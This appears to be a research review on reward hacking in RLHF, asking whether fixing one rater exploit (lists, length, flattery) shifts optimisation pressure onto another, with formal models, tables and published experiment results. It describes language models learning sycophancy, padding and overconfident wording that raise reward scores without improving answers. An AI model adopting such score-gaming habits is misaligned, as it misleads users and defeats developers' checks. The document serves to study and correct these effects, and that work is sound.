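# Do Rater Exploits Return in New Forms After They Are Corrected?

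## How raters' habits become a model's habits

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a widely used way to turn a language model, which at first only continues text, into an assistant whose answers people like. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which answer they will pick. Further training pushes the language model towards answers the second model scores highly. The idea is older than chatbots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons in 2017 to train programs that played Atari games and controlled simulated robots.

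Training on human ratings passes on raters' weaknesses along with their judgement. A rater in a hurry may pick the longer answer, or the one with bullet points, or the one that praises the question, when the other answer is just as good. A *rater exploit* is a feature like these that raises ratings without making answers better, and training amplifies it. Developers have corrected several exploits one at a time, and have often noticed another afterwards. How the training loop works determines whether the correction caused the new exploit and whether new ones will eventually stop appearing.

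### One prompt through the loop

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) includes the example question "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?" One answer names better heart health, stronger bones and improved mood in a plain sentence, and the other gives the same three benefits as a numbered list. When a rater picks one, the record holds the prompt, the two answers and the choice, but not the reason for it.

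Many thousands of such records go into fitting a *reward model*, which takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number r(x, y). The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. An answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance. Fitting adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the probabilities.

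Bharadwaj and colleagues found that in 2,500 comparisons from a public training set, raters chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had structure. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that rate corresponds to a lead of 0.64 points. Some of the lead may be deserved, since a list can be easier to read. But if the two exercise answers are equally good, the list gets all 0.64 points for its layout.

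The language model in training is called the *policy*, written π. It starts as a copy of a *reference model*, π_ref, and training looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x))

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is the *KL penalty*. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets the price of each unit of distance. Without the penalty the policy could drift into strange text that happens to score well. Algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) search for the maximum step by step, but the ideal solution has a simple form:

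π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Each answer keeps the probability it had under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

*Best-of-N* applies the same pressure without any training. The reference model writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. A larger N makes the selection stronger, so experiments can use the method as a substitute for training that takes less compute. If one exercise answer in ten is a list, and the reward model scores lists above otherwise equal prose, a list wins 81% of the time at N = 16.

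*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for the ideal policy shows that any policy implies a reward of β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), up to a term that depends only on the prompt. DPO substitutes this expression for r in the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the policy to predict the raters' choices. The policy can therefore still pick up raters' preference for lists, but it does so directly from their comparisons.

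### From a slight preference to a strong habit

Individual mistakes, such as misreading an answer or clicking the wrong button, cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but a bias that many raters share remains however much data a developer collects. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) apply this point to fatigue and distress. They argue that if working conditions push many annotators' choices in the same direction, averaging does not remove the resulting bias, and it enters the reward. They offer this as a hypothesis and have not measured the size of the effect, but the statistical point holds for any shared bias.

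Optimisation then sharpens whatever tilt is left. Suppose the reference model answers the exercise question with a list half the time, and that lists earn the 0.64-point bonus and differ from prose in nothing else. The formula for the ideal policy gives these shares:

| β | Share of answers that are lists |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65.5% |
| 0.5 | 78% |
| 0.2 | 96% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% |

At β = 1, the policy reproduces the raters' split. At lower values, it turns a two-to-one preference for lists into writing lists almost every time. With β = 0.1, even a reference model that wrote lists only a tenth of the time would end up writing them 98.5% of the time.

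Published experiments often set β lower still. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used 0.04 as its standard value, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) used 0.02. The table illustrates the direction of the effect but not its size in any actual model, because reward models differ in scale and real training stops well short of the ideal solution. The direction matches what happens in practice. In one dataset used in *A Long Way to Go*, the longer answer won only 55.7% of human comparisons, yet training increased the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens (word pieces).

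Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that, for any feature an answer either has or lacks, ideal training makes the feature more common exactly when answers with it have a higher average of exp(r/β) than answers without it. (Their β is the reciprocal of the one used above.) The size of the shift also depends on p(1 − p), where p is the feature's frequency in the reference model, so training cannot amplify flattery if the reference model never flatters.

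Their result also shows that a simple majority of raters is not quite the right measure. Under weak optimisation, the average log-odds of the choices matters, so a few pairs that raters decide almost unanimously can outweigh many mild preferences the other way. Under strong optimisation, rare answers with extreme scores can dominate.

Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, agreement scored higher on average. As N grew, best-of-N selection made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, so harder optimisation amplified whichever kind of answer the reward models favoured.

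The reason this bias so often concerns surface features is less settled. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) propose that when many human standards are reduced to one number, crude cues such as length and layout stand in for quality, and a policy can supply those cues more easily than better reasoning. They present this as a hypothesis that unifies many findings. It is plausible, but it does not predict which cue will matter next.

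### Three graders with different errors

Experiments on rater exploits use three kinds of grader. Human raters supply the original comparisons. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes a reward model as typically a language model that returns a score instead of text. An AI judge is a general-purpose language model that a researcher prompts to compare two answers to a question. Researchers use AI judges to compare finished systems and can also use them instead of people to produce training comparisons.

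The three make different mistakes. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) presented the same content in plain prose and in markdown, which adds headings, bullets and bold text. On 30 pairs, two human annotators chose markdown 57% of the time on average. Four of five AI judges chose it 73–97% of the time, and the fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time. The AI judges also differed in their preference for length. On a scale from −1 (always the shorter answer) to +1 (always the longer), Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12. The human baseline is rough because it comes from only two annotators. Newer models have since replaced all five judges, so the exact numbers will have changed.

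Bharadwaj and colleagues compared human raters, four reward models and three AI judges on the same pairs of answers. They rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time and collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature. The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness, but on only about 15% of those that tested list structure. The AI judges chose the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it roughly half the time and the reward models did so at a similar rate to people.

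These results also show why rates from different sets of answers should not be compared directly. The reward models chose the structured answer in 89.5% of the rewritten pairs, while raters chose it in 65.5% of pairs in the training data. This gap is weak evidence that the models exaggerated the raters' preference, because people judging the rewritten pairs mostly agreed with the models. Correlations measured on the same pairs are a fairer sign of exaggeration. Across all five features, the correlation between a feature and human choices averaged −0.12, compared with +0.36 for the choices of a strong reward model.

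Most experiments on corrections test the reward model and the AI judge. Singhal and colleagues, for example, measured quality with simulated annotators built on OpenAI models. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published mitigations and found that few were evaluated with human ratings, while most evaluations used AI judges and automatic benchmarks. So when an AI judge no longer rewards a habit, researchers learn little about whether people still reward it unless they also ask people.

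### What "a new exploit appeared after the fix" can mean

Suppose a developer removes the reward for lists, and some months later users complain that the assistant flatters them. The correction may have caused the flattery, because once lists no longer raise an answer's score, the highest-scoring answers may more often be flattering ones. This is *displacement*, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. It may instead be *unmasking*, where the flattery was just as strong before the correction but nobody remarked on it while every answer was full of bullet points. The flattery may also be unrelated to the correction and come from a change the developer made at the same time to the training data or the underlying model.

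*Overcorrection* makes answers worse without producing a second exploit. For example, the assistant may write prose where a reader needs numbered steps, or the correction may remove something else that was useful. Lamparth and colleagues distinguish overcorrection from displacement in their formal classification. The distinction matters because a developer can often fix overcorrection by weakening the correction, while displacement requires attention to another feature.

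A developer can tell these histories apart with a *matched run*, but not from user complaints. The developer trains two policies from the same reference model, on the same prompts and with the same settings, but leaves the correction out of one. The developer then compares answers from both policies with answers from the model as it was before any of the changes.

| History | Flattery in the earlier model | Flattery without the correction | Flattery with the correction |
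|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Lower | Lower | Higher |
| Unmasking | High | High | Equally high |
| Unrelated change | Low | High | Equally high |
| Overcorrection | Any level | Same as in the earlier model | Same, but lists are too rare or answers are worse |

The earlier model is needed because unmasking and an unrelated change look the same in the matched pair. A real case can also fit two rows, as when a correction both overshoots and strengthens another exploit.

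Lamparth and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind for a length penalty, training one small model at three penalty strengths, including zero, with four random seeds each. The model's expressed confidence in its answers was 0.81 before training. It stayed near that level without the penalty (0.80) and rose to 0.84 under the strongest one, so the penalty caused the rise, not RLHF in general. Successive public releases of a commercial model lack such a control because the data, base model and instructions usually change together.

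### Three candidate answers

Even a well-documented case of one exploit replacing another doesn't show whether new ones will keep appearing. Raters may overvalue only a few things, and developers may be nearing the end of the list. If so, later rounds of correction should turn up fewer exploits, and those should be familiar.

Perhaps new exploits will instead keep appearing but do less harm. Developers would notice the most damaging ones first, leaving minor habits such as a favourite phrase or an unnecessary closing offer of help. In the worst case, each correction would expose or create an exploit as harmful as the one it removed. Later exploits might even be worse for readers, since a persuasive false argument is harder to spot than padding.

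Wang and colleagues lean towards the view that the supply of exploits is unending. They argue that any single score must discard some of what people care about, and they call ad hoc patches insufficient. But their argument includes no count of the exploits and no estimate of their harm. Telling the three answers apart requires measuring, over repeated rounds, how many of the exploits found in each round are new and how much they reduce answer quality.

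Even if there are only a few exploits, developers can finish correcting them only if earlier corrections hold while later ones are made. Lamparth and colleagues point out that a correction can move a bias onto another feature, which then becomes the next round's target. If correcting a model's use of lists strengthens flattery, and correcting flattery brings back lists, developers could go on correcting these two exploits indefinitely.

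## Why removing one rewarded feature can strengthen another

The features of an answer tend to vary together, so rewarding one also changes the others. If a model's longer answers tend to be more hesitant, rewarding length makes the model sound less sure, and removing that reward makes it sound surer. Lamparth and colleagues built a formal model of this effect. The simplest version, a few lines of algebra, predicts which corrections will strengthen another exploit and which will weaken it.

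### Length and confidence in a simple model

Suppose a reward model scores answers on only two features, their length and how confident they sound. Each feature follows a bell curve among the reference model's answers. Measure both in standard deviations from the reference model's average, so that each starts with an average of 0. The reward is a weighted sum:

r = c₁ · length + c₂ · confidence

The ideal policy again gives each answer its reference probability multiplied by exp(r/β). Multiplying a bell curve by an exponential of this kind slides the curve along without changing its shape. The averages move by

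shift = Σc / β

Here c is the list of reward weights. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies in the reference model's answers and how the features vary together. If both variances are 1 and the correlation is ρ, the formula becomes

shift in length = (c₁ + ρc₂) / β

shift in confidence = (c₂ + ρc₁) / β

Each feature moves because of its own reward and also, through the correlation, because of the reward for the other.

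Let both weights and β equal 1, and let ρ be −0.5, so that longer answers tend to sound less confident. Training then raises both features by 0.5. The reward for confidence raises confidence by 1, but the reward for length lowers it by 0.5. If the developer then removes the reward for length, the shift in confidence doubles from 0.5 to 1. Length falls to 0.5 below the reference model's level, even though the reward no longer depends on length, because confident answers tend to be shorter. A developer who checked only length would think the correction had worked better than planned.

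At ρ = +0.5, removing the reward for length weakens both exploits. Length falls from 1.5 to 0.5, and confidence falls from 1.5 to 1. At ρ = 0, removing the reward for length leaves confidence unchanged at 1.

In general, removing a reward of size a for length changes confidence by −ρa/β. This change does not depend on the reward for confidence, but the final level of confidence does. If confident wording earns nothing and ρ is −0.5, confidence is −0.5 before the correction and returns to 0 afterwards. The policy then sounds as confident as the reference model, so this increase is not an exploit. For confidence to end up above the reference model's level, either confident wording must earn a reward or the correction must go too far.

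Developers can easily overcorrect for length, because they often choose a penalty by hand without knowing how large a reward it has to cancel. If the penalty changes the weight on length from +1 to −1, confidence at ρ = −0.5 rises to 1.5, three times its value before the correction. Such a penalty would raise confidence above the reference level even if confident wording earned no reward.

Lamparth and colleagues also analyzed a version with an added reward term that rises with the square of the first feature. This term made the shifts larger but did not reverse them. They then simulated 100,000 comparisons, fitted a reward model to them and repeated this 50 times for each of eight settings. Every run had the predicted outcome. This confirms the algebra but does not show how well it fits real text, because the simulated features were designed to follow bell curves.

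### Training to a fixed distance

So far β has stayed the same before and after the correction. With β fixed, the corrected policy often ends up closer to the reference model because fewer features are rewarded. With uncorrelated features, the KL divergence is half the sum of the squared shifts. It is ½(1² + 1²) = 1 before the correction and ½(0² + 1²) = 0.5 afterwards.

If training continues, or the developer lowers β, until the policy is as far from the reference model as before, confidence rises from 1 to √2 (about 1.41) because it is now the only feature contributing to that distance. This happens even though the two features are uncorrelated.

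| Correlation | Both features earn reward | No reward for length, same β | No reward for length, same KL distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | length 0.5, confidence 0.5 | length −0.5, confidence 1 | length −0.5, confidence 1 |
| 0 | length 1, confidence 1 | length 0, confidence 1 | length 0, confidence 1.41 |
| +0.5 | length 1.5, confidence 1.5 | length 0.5, confidence 1 | length 0.87, confidence 1.73 |

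Confidence is higher in the last column than in the first column of shifts in every row, including the row where the two features tend to occur together. This holds in general because, among all policies at a given distance from the reference model, the one that maximises confidence alone is by definition the most confident. So if a correction leaves only one feature in the reward and the distance stays the same, that feature cannot decrease.

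This second route is less alarming than the table suggests, because real rewards also track quality. The example can include true quality as a third uncorrelated feature with a weight of 1. Removing the reward for length and training to the old distance then strengthens both remaining features, raising confidence and quality from 1 to 1.22.

Developers can hold the distance from the reference model roughly fixed without intending to. Lamparth and colleagues note that PPO training commonly divides rewards by their spread within each batch. Removing one source of reward narrows the spread, so the division magnifies the remaining rewards, much as a lower β would. In the uncorrelated example, this raises the shift in confidence from 0.71 to 1, again by 41%. Best-of-N selection behaves similarly because that distance depends almost entirely on N. With N = 16, the average confidence of the chosen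 answer would rise from 1.25 to 1.77.

Lamparth and colleagues describe a correction as redirecting "optimization pressure" onto other features. The phrase suits this second route better than the first, because at a fixed β the pressure removed from one feature doesn't have to move to another. If the features are uncorrelated, the pressure towards length disappears.

### When to expect displacement

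A weaker version of the result holds even though real features do not follow bell curves and real reward models are not weighted sums of two features. If the developer cuts the reward for length by a small amount δ, the ideal policy's average confidence changes by −δ · Cov(length, confidence) / β. The covariance is calculated over the current policy's own answers, so it can change during training.

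The relevant covariance is also among different answers to the *same* prompt. Hard questions may get answers that are both long and hesitant, while the long and short answers to any one question sound equally confident. Pooling all the answers would then show a negative correlation between length and confidence, but a length correction would not raise confidence, because the policy can only shift between answers to the same prompt.

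Lamparth and colleagues cite findings that models write longer, more qualified answers when they are uncertain, and that reward models give higher scores to confident wording. Together, these tendencies would produce the first route, and they are consistent with the rise in confidence under the length penalty. But differences in difficulty between questions could account for much of the link between length and uncertainty, which makes this evidence harder to use.

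The evidence is mixed on whether correcting for length increases flattery. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the poster's actions were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after adjusting for differences between models and between posts. This suggests that correcting for length should encourage models to take the user's side. However, they also cite work by Beigi and colleagues in which training a policy to exploit either flattery or verbosity increased the other as well, which suggests that correcting one should reduce both. The Reddit data cannot resolve this because they include only one answer per model for each post, so they do not show how a model's answers to the same post vary. Flattery may also take several forms that relate to length differently.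 When the same models gave a separate verdict on who was at fault, siding with the poster had no reliable association with the length of the model's full answer.

Correcting one exploit is likely to strengthen another if the other still earns reward and the policy's answers to a given prompt tend to have more of one feature when they have less of the other. An excessive penalty makes the effect larger. However the two features are correlated, the other exploit is also likely to grow when the developer trains to the same distance as before and the policy has few other ways to increase its reward.

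Displacement is unlikely when two features usually appear together, as headings and bullet points plausibly do, and β stays fixed relative to the scale of the reward. Correcting one should then also reduce the other. Shapira and colleagues' result also implies that training cannot strengthen a habit that the reference model never shows.

Before training, a developer can sample several answers to each of a few hundred prompts and measure their features to see which ones trade off against the one they plan to correct. Repeating the measurement during training would catch changes in these correlations. This only covers features that someone has thought to measure.

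### Six possible outcomes

Whether a correction strengthens another exploit does not determine whether it makes the answers worse. In the bell-curve model, suppose true quality is a third feature with weight w, and its correlation with length in the reference model is σ. Removing a reward of a for length then changes the true value of the answers by −σaw/β, which does not depend on the correlation between length and confidence. The correction lowers true value if longer answers are usually better (σ > 0) and raises it if padding crowds out substance (σ < 0).

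Lamparth and colleagues combine the two questions into a classification of outcomes. In plain words it is:

| Change in true quality | Other exploits stay the same | Another exploit changes |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Success | Success with displacement |
| No change | No effect | Neutral displacement |
| Worse | Overcorrection | Harmful displacement |

Success with displacement is the easiest outcome to mistake for plain success, because the answers really are better. A developer who sees the improvement may stop checking for other exploits and miss that the second one has grown stronger.

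Weakening the correction does not always fix overcorrection, because if the feature carries something useful, such as the detail in a longer explanation, even a partial correction loses some of it. Lamparth and colleagues suggest trying a range of strengths to see whether any weaker penalty gives better answers than no penalty. In the bell-curve model with a positive σ, quality falls in direct proportion to the strength of the correction, so no strength improves the answers.

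The classification is useful, but it counts any change in another exploit, whether the exploit grows or shrinks. The correction at ρ = +0.5, which made answers both shorter and less overconfident, therefore belongs in the right-hand column. In the simulations, the second feature changed in five of the eight settings and fell in four of those, which most readers would call a welcome side effect.

"Harmful" here means only that quality fell while another exploit changed, not that the other exploit caused the fall. In the model it cannot have caused it, because confidence has no effect on true quality there. The formal definition of a spurious feature requires that the feature make no difference to how good the answer is when everything else is equal. Confident wording that leads a reader to trust a false claim does make a difference, so a strict reading of the definition would leave out some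 of the exploits that matter most. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that their approach misses some cases of displacement when features carry information about quality.

The classification compares averages, so it would miss a policy that became more confident on hard questions and less confident on easy ones by the same amount. Measured averages always differ a little by chance. Lamparth and colleagues recommend ignoring changes smaller than the sampling error, but they count displacement if any single feature crosses its threshold, because they prefer false alarms to missed cases. If twenty independent features each had a 5% chance of crossing their thresholds by chance, at least one would cross 64% of the time even if the correction had changed nothing.

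### Shortcuts in image recognition

Image recognition researchers described a similar pattern before language model researchers named it. A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the right label in the training pictures but is not part of what the label means. A classifier might recognise a volleyball by the background or by an object that often appears beside it. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when a picture contains several shortcuts and a developer suppresses one.

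The researchers built a dataset called UrbanCars for testing whether a classifier can tell city cars from country cars. The background and a second object usually match the type of car, but the researchers control each cue separately. They can show the classifier a city car against a country background, beside a country object, or both, and compare the errors. They also made a second test set, ImageNet-W, by adding a watermark to ordinary photographs, after finding that nearly every modern vision model used watermarks as a shortcut.

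Li and colleagues found that many methods that reduced reliance on one shortcut increased reliance on another, including methods designed to combat shortcuts. Their method, Last Layer Ensemble, avoided the problem by addressing several shortcuts together. It makes a separate prediction for each kind of altered picture and combines the predictions according to which alteration it detects. This requires the developer to know which cues to alter.

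*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026), a later analysis, explains how the pattern can arise in a simple linear classifier, where every cue adds to or subtracts from a total and the sign of the total decides the label. Suppose the car counts for 2, the background for 3 and the object for 2. A city car against a country background but beside a city object scores 2 − 3 + 2 = 1, so the classifier correctly labels it a city car. If the developer makes the classifier ignore objects, the same picture scores 2 − 3 = −1 and the classifier gets it wrong.

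Misleading backgrounds now cause more errors, even though the background still counts for 3. Before the correction, the object happened to outweigh it. The correction only exposed an existing reliance on backgrounds, which is closer to unmasking than to displacement, but a tester could easily conclude that the classifier had switched from objects to backgrounds. The hardest pictures, in which both cues mislead, move from −3 to −1, so they are still misclassified but by a smaller margin. Alavi proved that in this model, accuracy on the worst-affected group of pictures never falls as the developer corrects more shortcuts, even while accuracy on some other groups does.

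In simulations of 19,200 combinations of corrections, shortcuts and groups of pictures, the direction of the change in accuracy matched the theory 99.4% of the time, and 98.4% of the predicted losses occurred. When Alavi corrected half of the training examples, only 35% of the predicted losses occurred, because the classifier kept some weight on the shortcuts the developer was trying to remove. Deep networks trained on pictures of cats and dogs with four artificial cues, such as a coloured tint or a border, also showed the predicted pattern.

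The classifier case resembles that of length and confidence because in both, a correction removes something that was offsetting a second bias, while the weight on the second bias stays the same. But a classifier cannot add more background to the pictures it receives, whereas a policy writes its own answers, so removing the offset gives readers more overconfident text. Rescaling also affects a policy but not this kind of classifier. Doubling every cue's weight leaves the sign of the total unchanged, while doubling a reward has the same effect as halving β. Alavi's reassuring result about the worst case therefore does not carry over to RLHF.

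UrbanCars also comes with a complete list of its shortcuts and a correct label for every picture, while rated text has neither. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that even in supervised learning, tests usually show that a model avoids the known shortcuts but not what it relies on instead.

### Pay and incomplete goals

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modeled a version of this problem in 1991, for a worker who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If working on one task makes it harder to work on another, paying more for the measured task draws effort away from the rest. A teacher paid by test results may spend less time on curiosity or good writing. Cutting the pay for one task can likewise shift effort to another task that still pays.

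In the bell-curve model, moving the average features by δ incurs a KL penalty of (β/2) · δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, which has the same form as a worker's rising cost of effort in Holmström and Milgrom's model. Negatively correlated features act like tasks that compete for the worker's time. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when important tasks are hard to measure, an employer may do best to weaken incentives for every task or pay a flat wage. The equivalent for a language model is a higher β, which reduces every exploit along with the genuine improvements.

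The analogy does not explain well why the tasks compete. A worker has a fixed number of hours in a day, but sounding confident takes no time away from writing at length. The trade-off in the model comes from the reference model's existing tendencies and the penalty for departing from them, so a different reference model could have a different trade-off, or none. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designing rewards with writing contracts more broadly, as both have to turn an intended goal into workable terms.

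*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) considers a reward that leaves out some of the things people value. As optimisation continues, the system sacrifices what the reward omits, and the true value of the outcome eventually falls. The paper's real-world example is a recommendation system that maximises clicks and so spreads clickbait and misinformation. An answer that gains polish at the expense of accuracy follows the same pattern.

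Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is less informative about displacement because it starts from a fixed reward with something missing, while displacement concerns what happens after a developer removes one thing the reward should not have included. The model also assumes competition for limited resources, which fits the world at large better than the wording of an answer, where accuracy and polish can often improve together. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell argue that when nobody can list everything of value, the incentives should keep adjusting as the system's behaviour changes. For rated text, that means correcting the reward repeatedly.

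## Why passing a bias test does not show the bias is gone

Developers who repeatedly correct a reward need to know whether each correction worked. They usually check by using the corrected reward model to score a fixed collection of answers, called an audit set. They look at whether longer answers still score higher, or at how often the model picks the better of two answers. But the correction takes effect on the policy outputs, which are the answers the policy writes after training against the new reward. Lamparth and colleagues call this the measurement-versus-optimization gap and prove that no score computed on the audit set alone can close it.

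### A test that passes by construction

Many corrections estimate how much reward a feature earns and subtract that amount. In the simplest version, the developer finds the weights g that best fit

r ≈ g₁ · length + g₂ · confidence + …

over the audit set, then replaces the reward with r′ = r − g₁ · length. Anyone who refits the weights on the same answers will get exactly 0 for length and the old values for everything else. This looks like the clean removal of one bias, but it follows from the arithmetic and would hold whatever happened to the policy.

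The weight can be different on other answers because reward rarely rises linearly with length. Lamparth and colleagues cite a finding that an uncorrected reward model's scores level off beyond about 100 tokens. Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 points per token up to 100 tokens and nothing after that. A developer who fits the correction on answers shorter than 100 tokens will subtract 0.01 points per token from every answer. If the policy writes answers of 200 to 300 tokens, a 300-token answer will score one point below an equally good 200-token answer. The corrected scores now favor shorter answers, and the audit doesn't detect this because none of the answers in its test set are long enough.

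In one of their simulations, the choice of audit set determined whether subtracting the estimated bias raised or lowered true quality. The reward contained both a feature and its square. The fitted weight on the feature was −1.40 when the audit answers averaged 1.5 standard deviations below the reference model's on that feature, and +1.00 when the averages matched. Subtracting the first estimate raised true quality by 0.14, while subtracting the second lowered it by 0.10, with the same reward model, reference model and β.

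### Four reference models with identical test results

In the theorem, only the reference model changes, while the reward model, the correction, the audit set and β stay fixed. The audit results then stay the same, but the outcome of the correction changes.

The proof uses the bell-curve model. Each answer has a length, a level of confidence and a true quality. The reward model adds the three together, and the correction removes length:

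r = length + confidence + quality

r′ = confidence + quality

The three features are uncorrelated in the audit set, but in the reference models length may be correlated with confidence, quality, or both. The ideal policy's averages are again Σc/β, so they depend on these correlations. The table compares a policy trained on r with one trained on r′, for β = 1.

| Reference model | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Confidence, r → r′ | Quality, r → r′ | Outcome |
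|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 1 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 | Success |
| B | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 | Success with displacement |
| C | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.5 → 1 | 1.1 → 1 | Harmful displacement |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 1 → 1 | 1.5 → 1 | Overcorrection |

The correction lowers quality in D, where longer answers tend to be better, and raises it in A, where they tend to be worse. Confidence falls in B and C, which still counts as displacement in the classification. Changing the correlation from 0.5 to −0.5 makes confidence rise by 0.5 instead and doesn't affect the rest of the proof.

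A tester with only the audit set sees the same answers, features and scores in all four cases, so every statistic calculated from them must be the same. Knowing the true quality of every audit answer doesn't change this. Adding harder comparisons or measuring more features doesn't help either, because the larger audit set would also be identical in all four cases.

The corrected policies also all have the same average confidence and quality, but they differ in what the correction changed. A tester who looks only at those two averages in the corrected policy's answers cannot tell the cases apart, and needs to compare them with the policy trained on the uncorrected reward.

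The theorem applies to public benchmarks for reward models, such as RewardBench and RM-Bench. These two measure how often a reward model prefers the better answer in a fixed collection. Neither takes the reference model into account, so two developers who use the same reward model to train different language models would see the same score but might get opposite results.

The theorem proves that such cases exist but not how common they are, so it does not make audit scores useless. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wen and colleagues optimised policies against ten reward models of varying accuracy and judged the results with the other reward models. The rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and policy performance was 0.75 under best-of-N and 0.61 under PPO. These correlations are strong enough to help a developer choose a reward model, but too weak to confirm that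 a particular correction worked.

Audit answers can also be enough in one case, when the reference model wrote them and the tester knows β. The tester can then estimate what the ideal policy for r would write by weighting each answer by exp(r/β), and do the same for r′ with exp(r′/β), without training either policy. The estimate becomes unreliable as the policy moves away from the reference model, because few of the sampled answers resemble the ones the policy would write. In the bell-curve model, the effective share of the sample is exp(−2 · KL), which is about 5% at a KL divergence of 1.5 and one answer in 22,000 at a divergence of 5.

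### Measuring what the policy writes

A companion theorem gives a set of measurements that is enough to determine which outcome occurred. The tester does matched runs with and without the correction, then measures how true quality and the average of every off-target feature differ between the two policies. These differences also define the outcomes, so the proof is short and the theorem is most useful as a list of what to measure. The theorem also covers DPO, where there may be no separate reward model to audit, because the measurements require only the two policies' answers.

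True quality is hard to measure, so testers use substitutes, and their conclusions can depend on which substitute they choose. When Lamparth and colleagues trained a model with a length penalty, its accuracy held steady on multiple-choice questions but fell on open-ended trivia questions. A tester who relied on the multiple-choice questions would have missed the drop.

The guarantee also covers only the features on the tester's list. Someone who measures length, confidence and flattery can rule out displacement onto those three, but if the correction led the policy to invent quotations, the test would miss it. In an audit by Zifan Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, cited by Lamparth and colleagues, the reward model used in the length-penalty experiment gave higher scores to answers with a fabricated quotation from a named official, and to answers with triple spaces between words. Few testers would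 have thought to list triple spaces. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend that testers claim only "no substitution within the measured panel", even after a thorough test.

### Two length corrections under best-of-64

Lamparth and colleagues re-tested two published corrections for length bias. The calibration method in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) estimates the average reward at each length and subtracts it. Mechanistic reward shaping, from *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal state.

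Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, wrote 64 answers to each of 512 general instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark and 807 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Five reward models each selected the answer they scored highest, with and without each correction. The researchers had fitted the corrections on separate prompts.

Calibration passed the usual test. Across all the AlpacaEval answers, the average absolute correlation between length and reward for the five reward models fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average absolute correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116. After calibration, the four newer reward models all tended to give shorter answers higher rewards.

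The correlation between length and score across all prompts can differ from the correlation within a single prompt, because prompts differ. Suppose answers to a simple question average 100 words and score about 1, while answers to a request for an essay average 300 words and score about 3. Within each prompt, length does not affect the score. In the pooled data, each extra word appears to add about 0.01 points, and subtracting that amount removes the pooled correlation. Among the essays, however, a 350-word answer now scores a point less than an equally good 250-word one. The correction has introduced a bias against longer answers into comparisons between answers to the same prompt, which are the comparisons used in selection.

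On the mathematics problems, calibration also increased the average size of the within-prompt correlation, from 0.076 to 0.096, but there all five reward models ended up favouring longer answers. That could happen if harder problems have longer solutions with lower scores, which would make length look like a disadvantage in the pooled data.

The next table compares these within-prompt correlations on AlpacaEval with the quality of the selected answers. The win rate is the length-adjusted share of comparisons in which an AI judge preferred the answer selected with the correction to the one selected without it.

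| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Correlation, calibration | Correlation, reward shaping | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Allen Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
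| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

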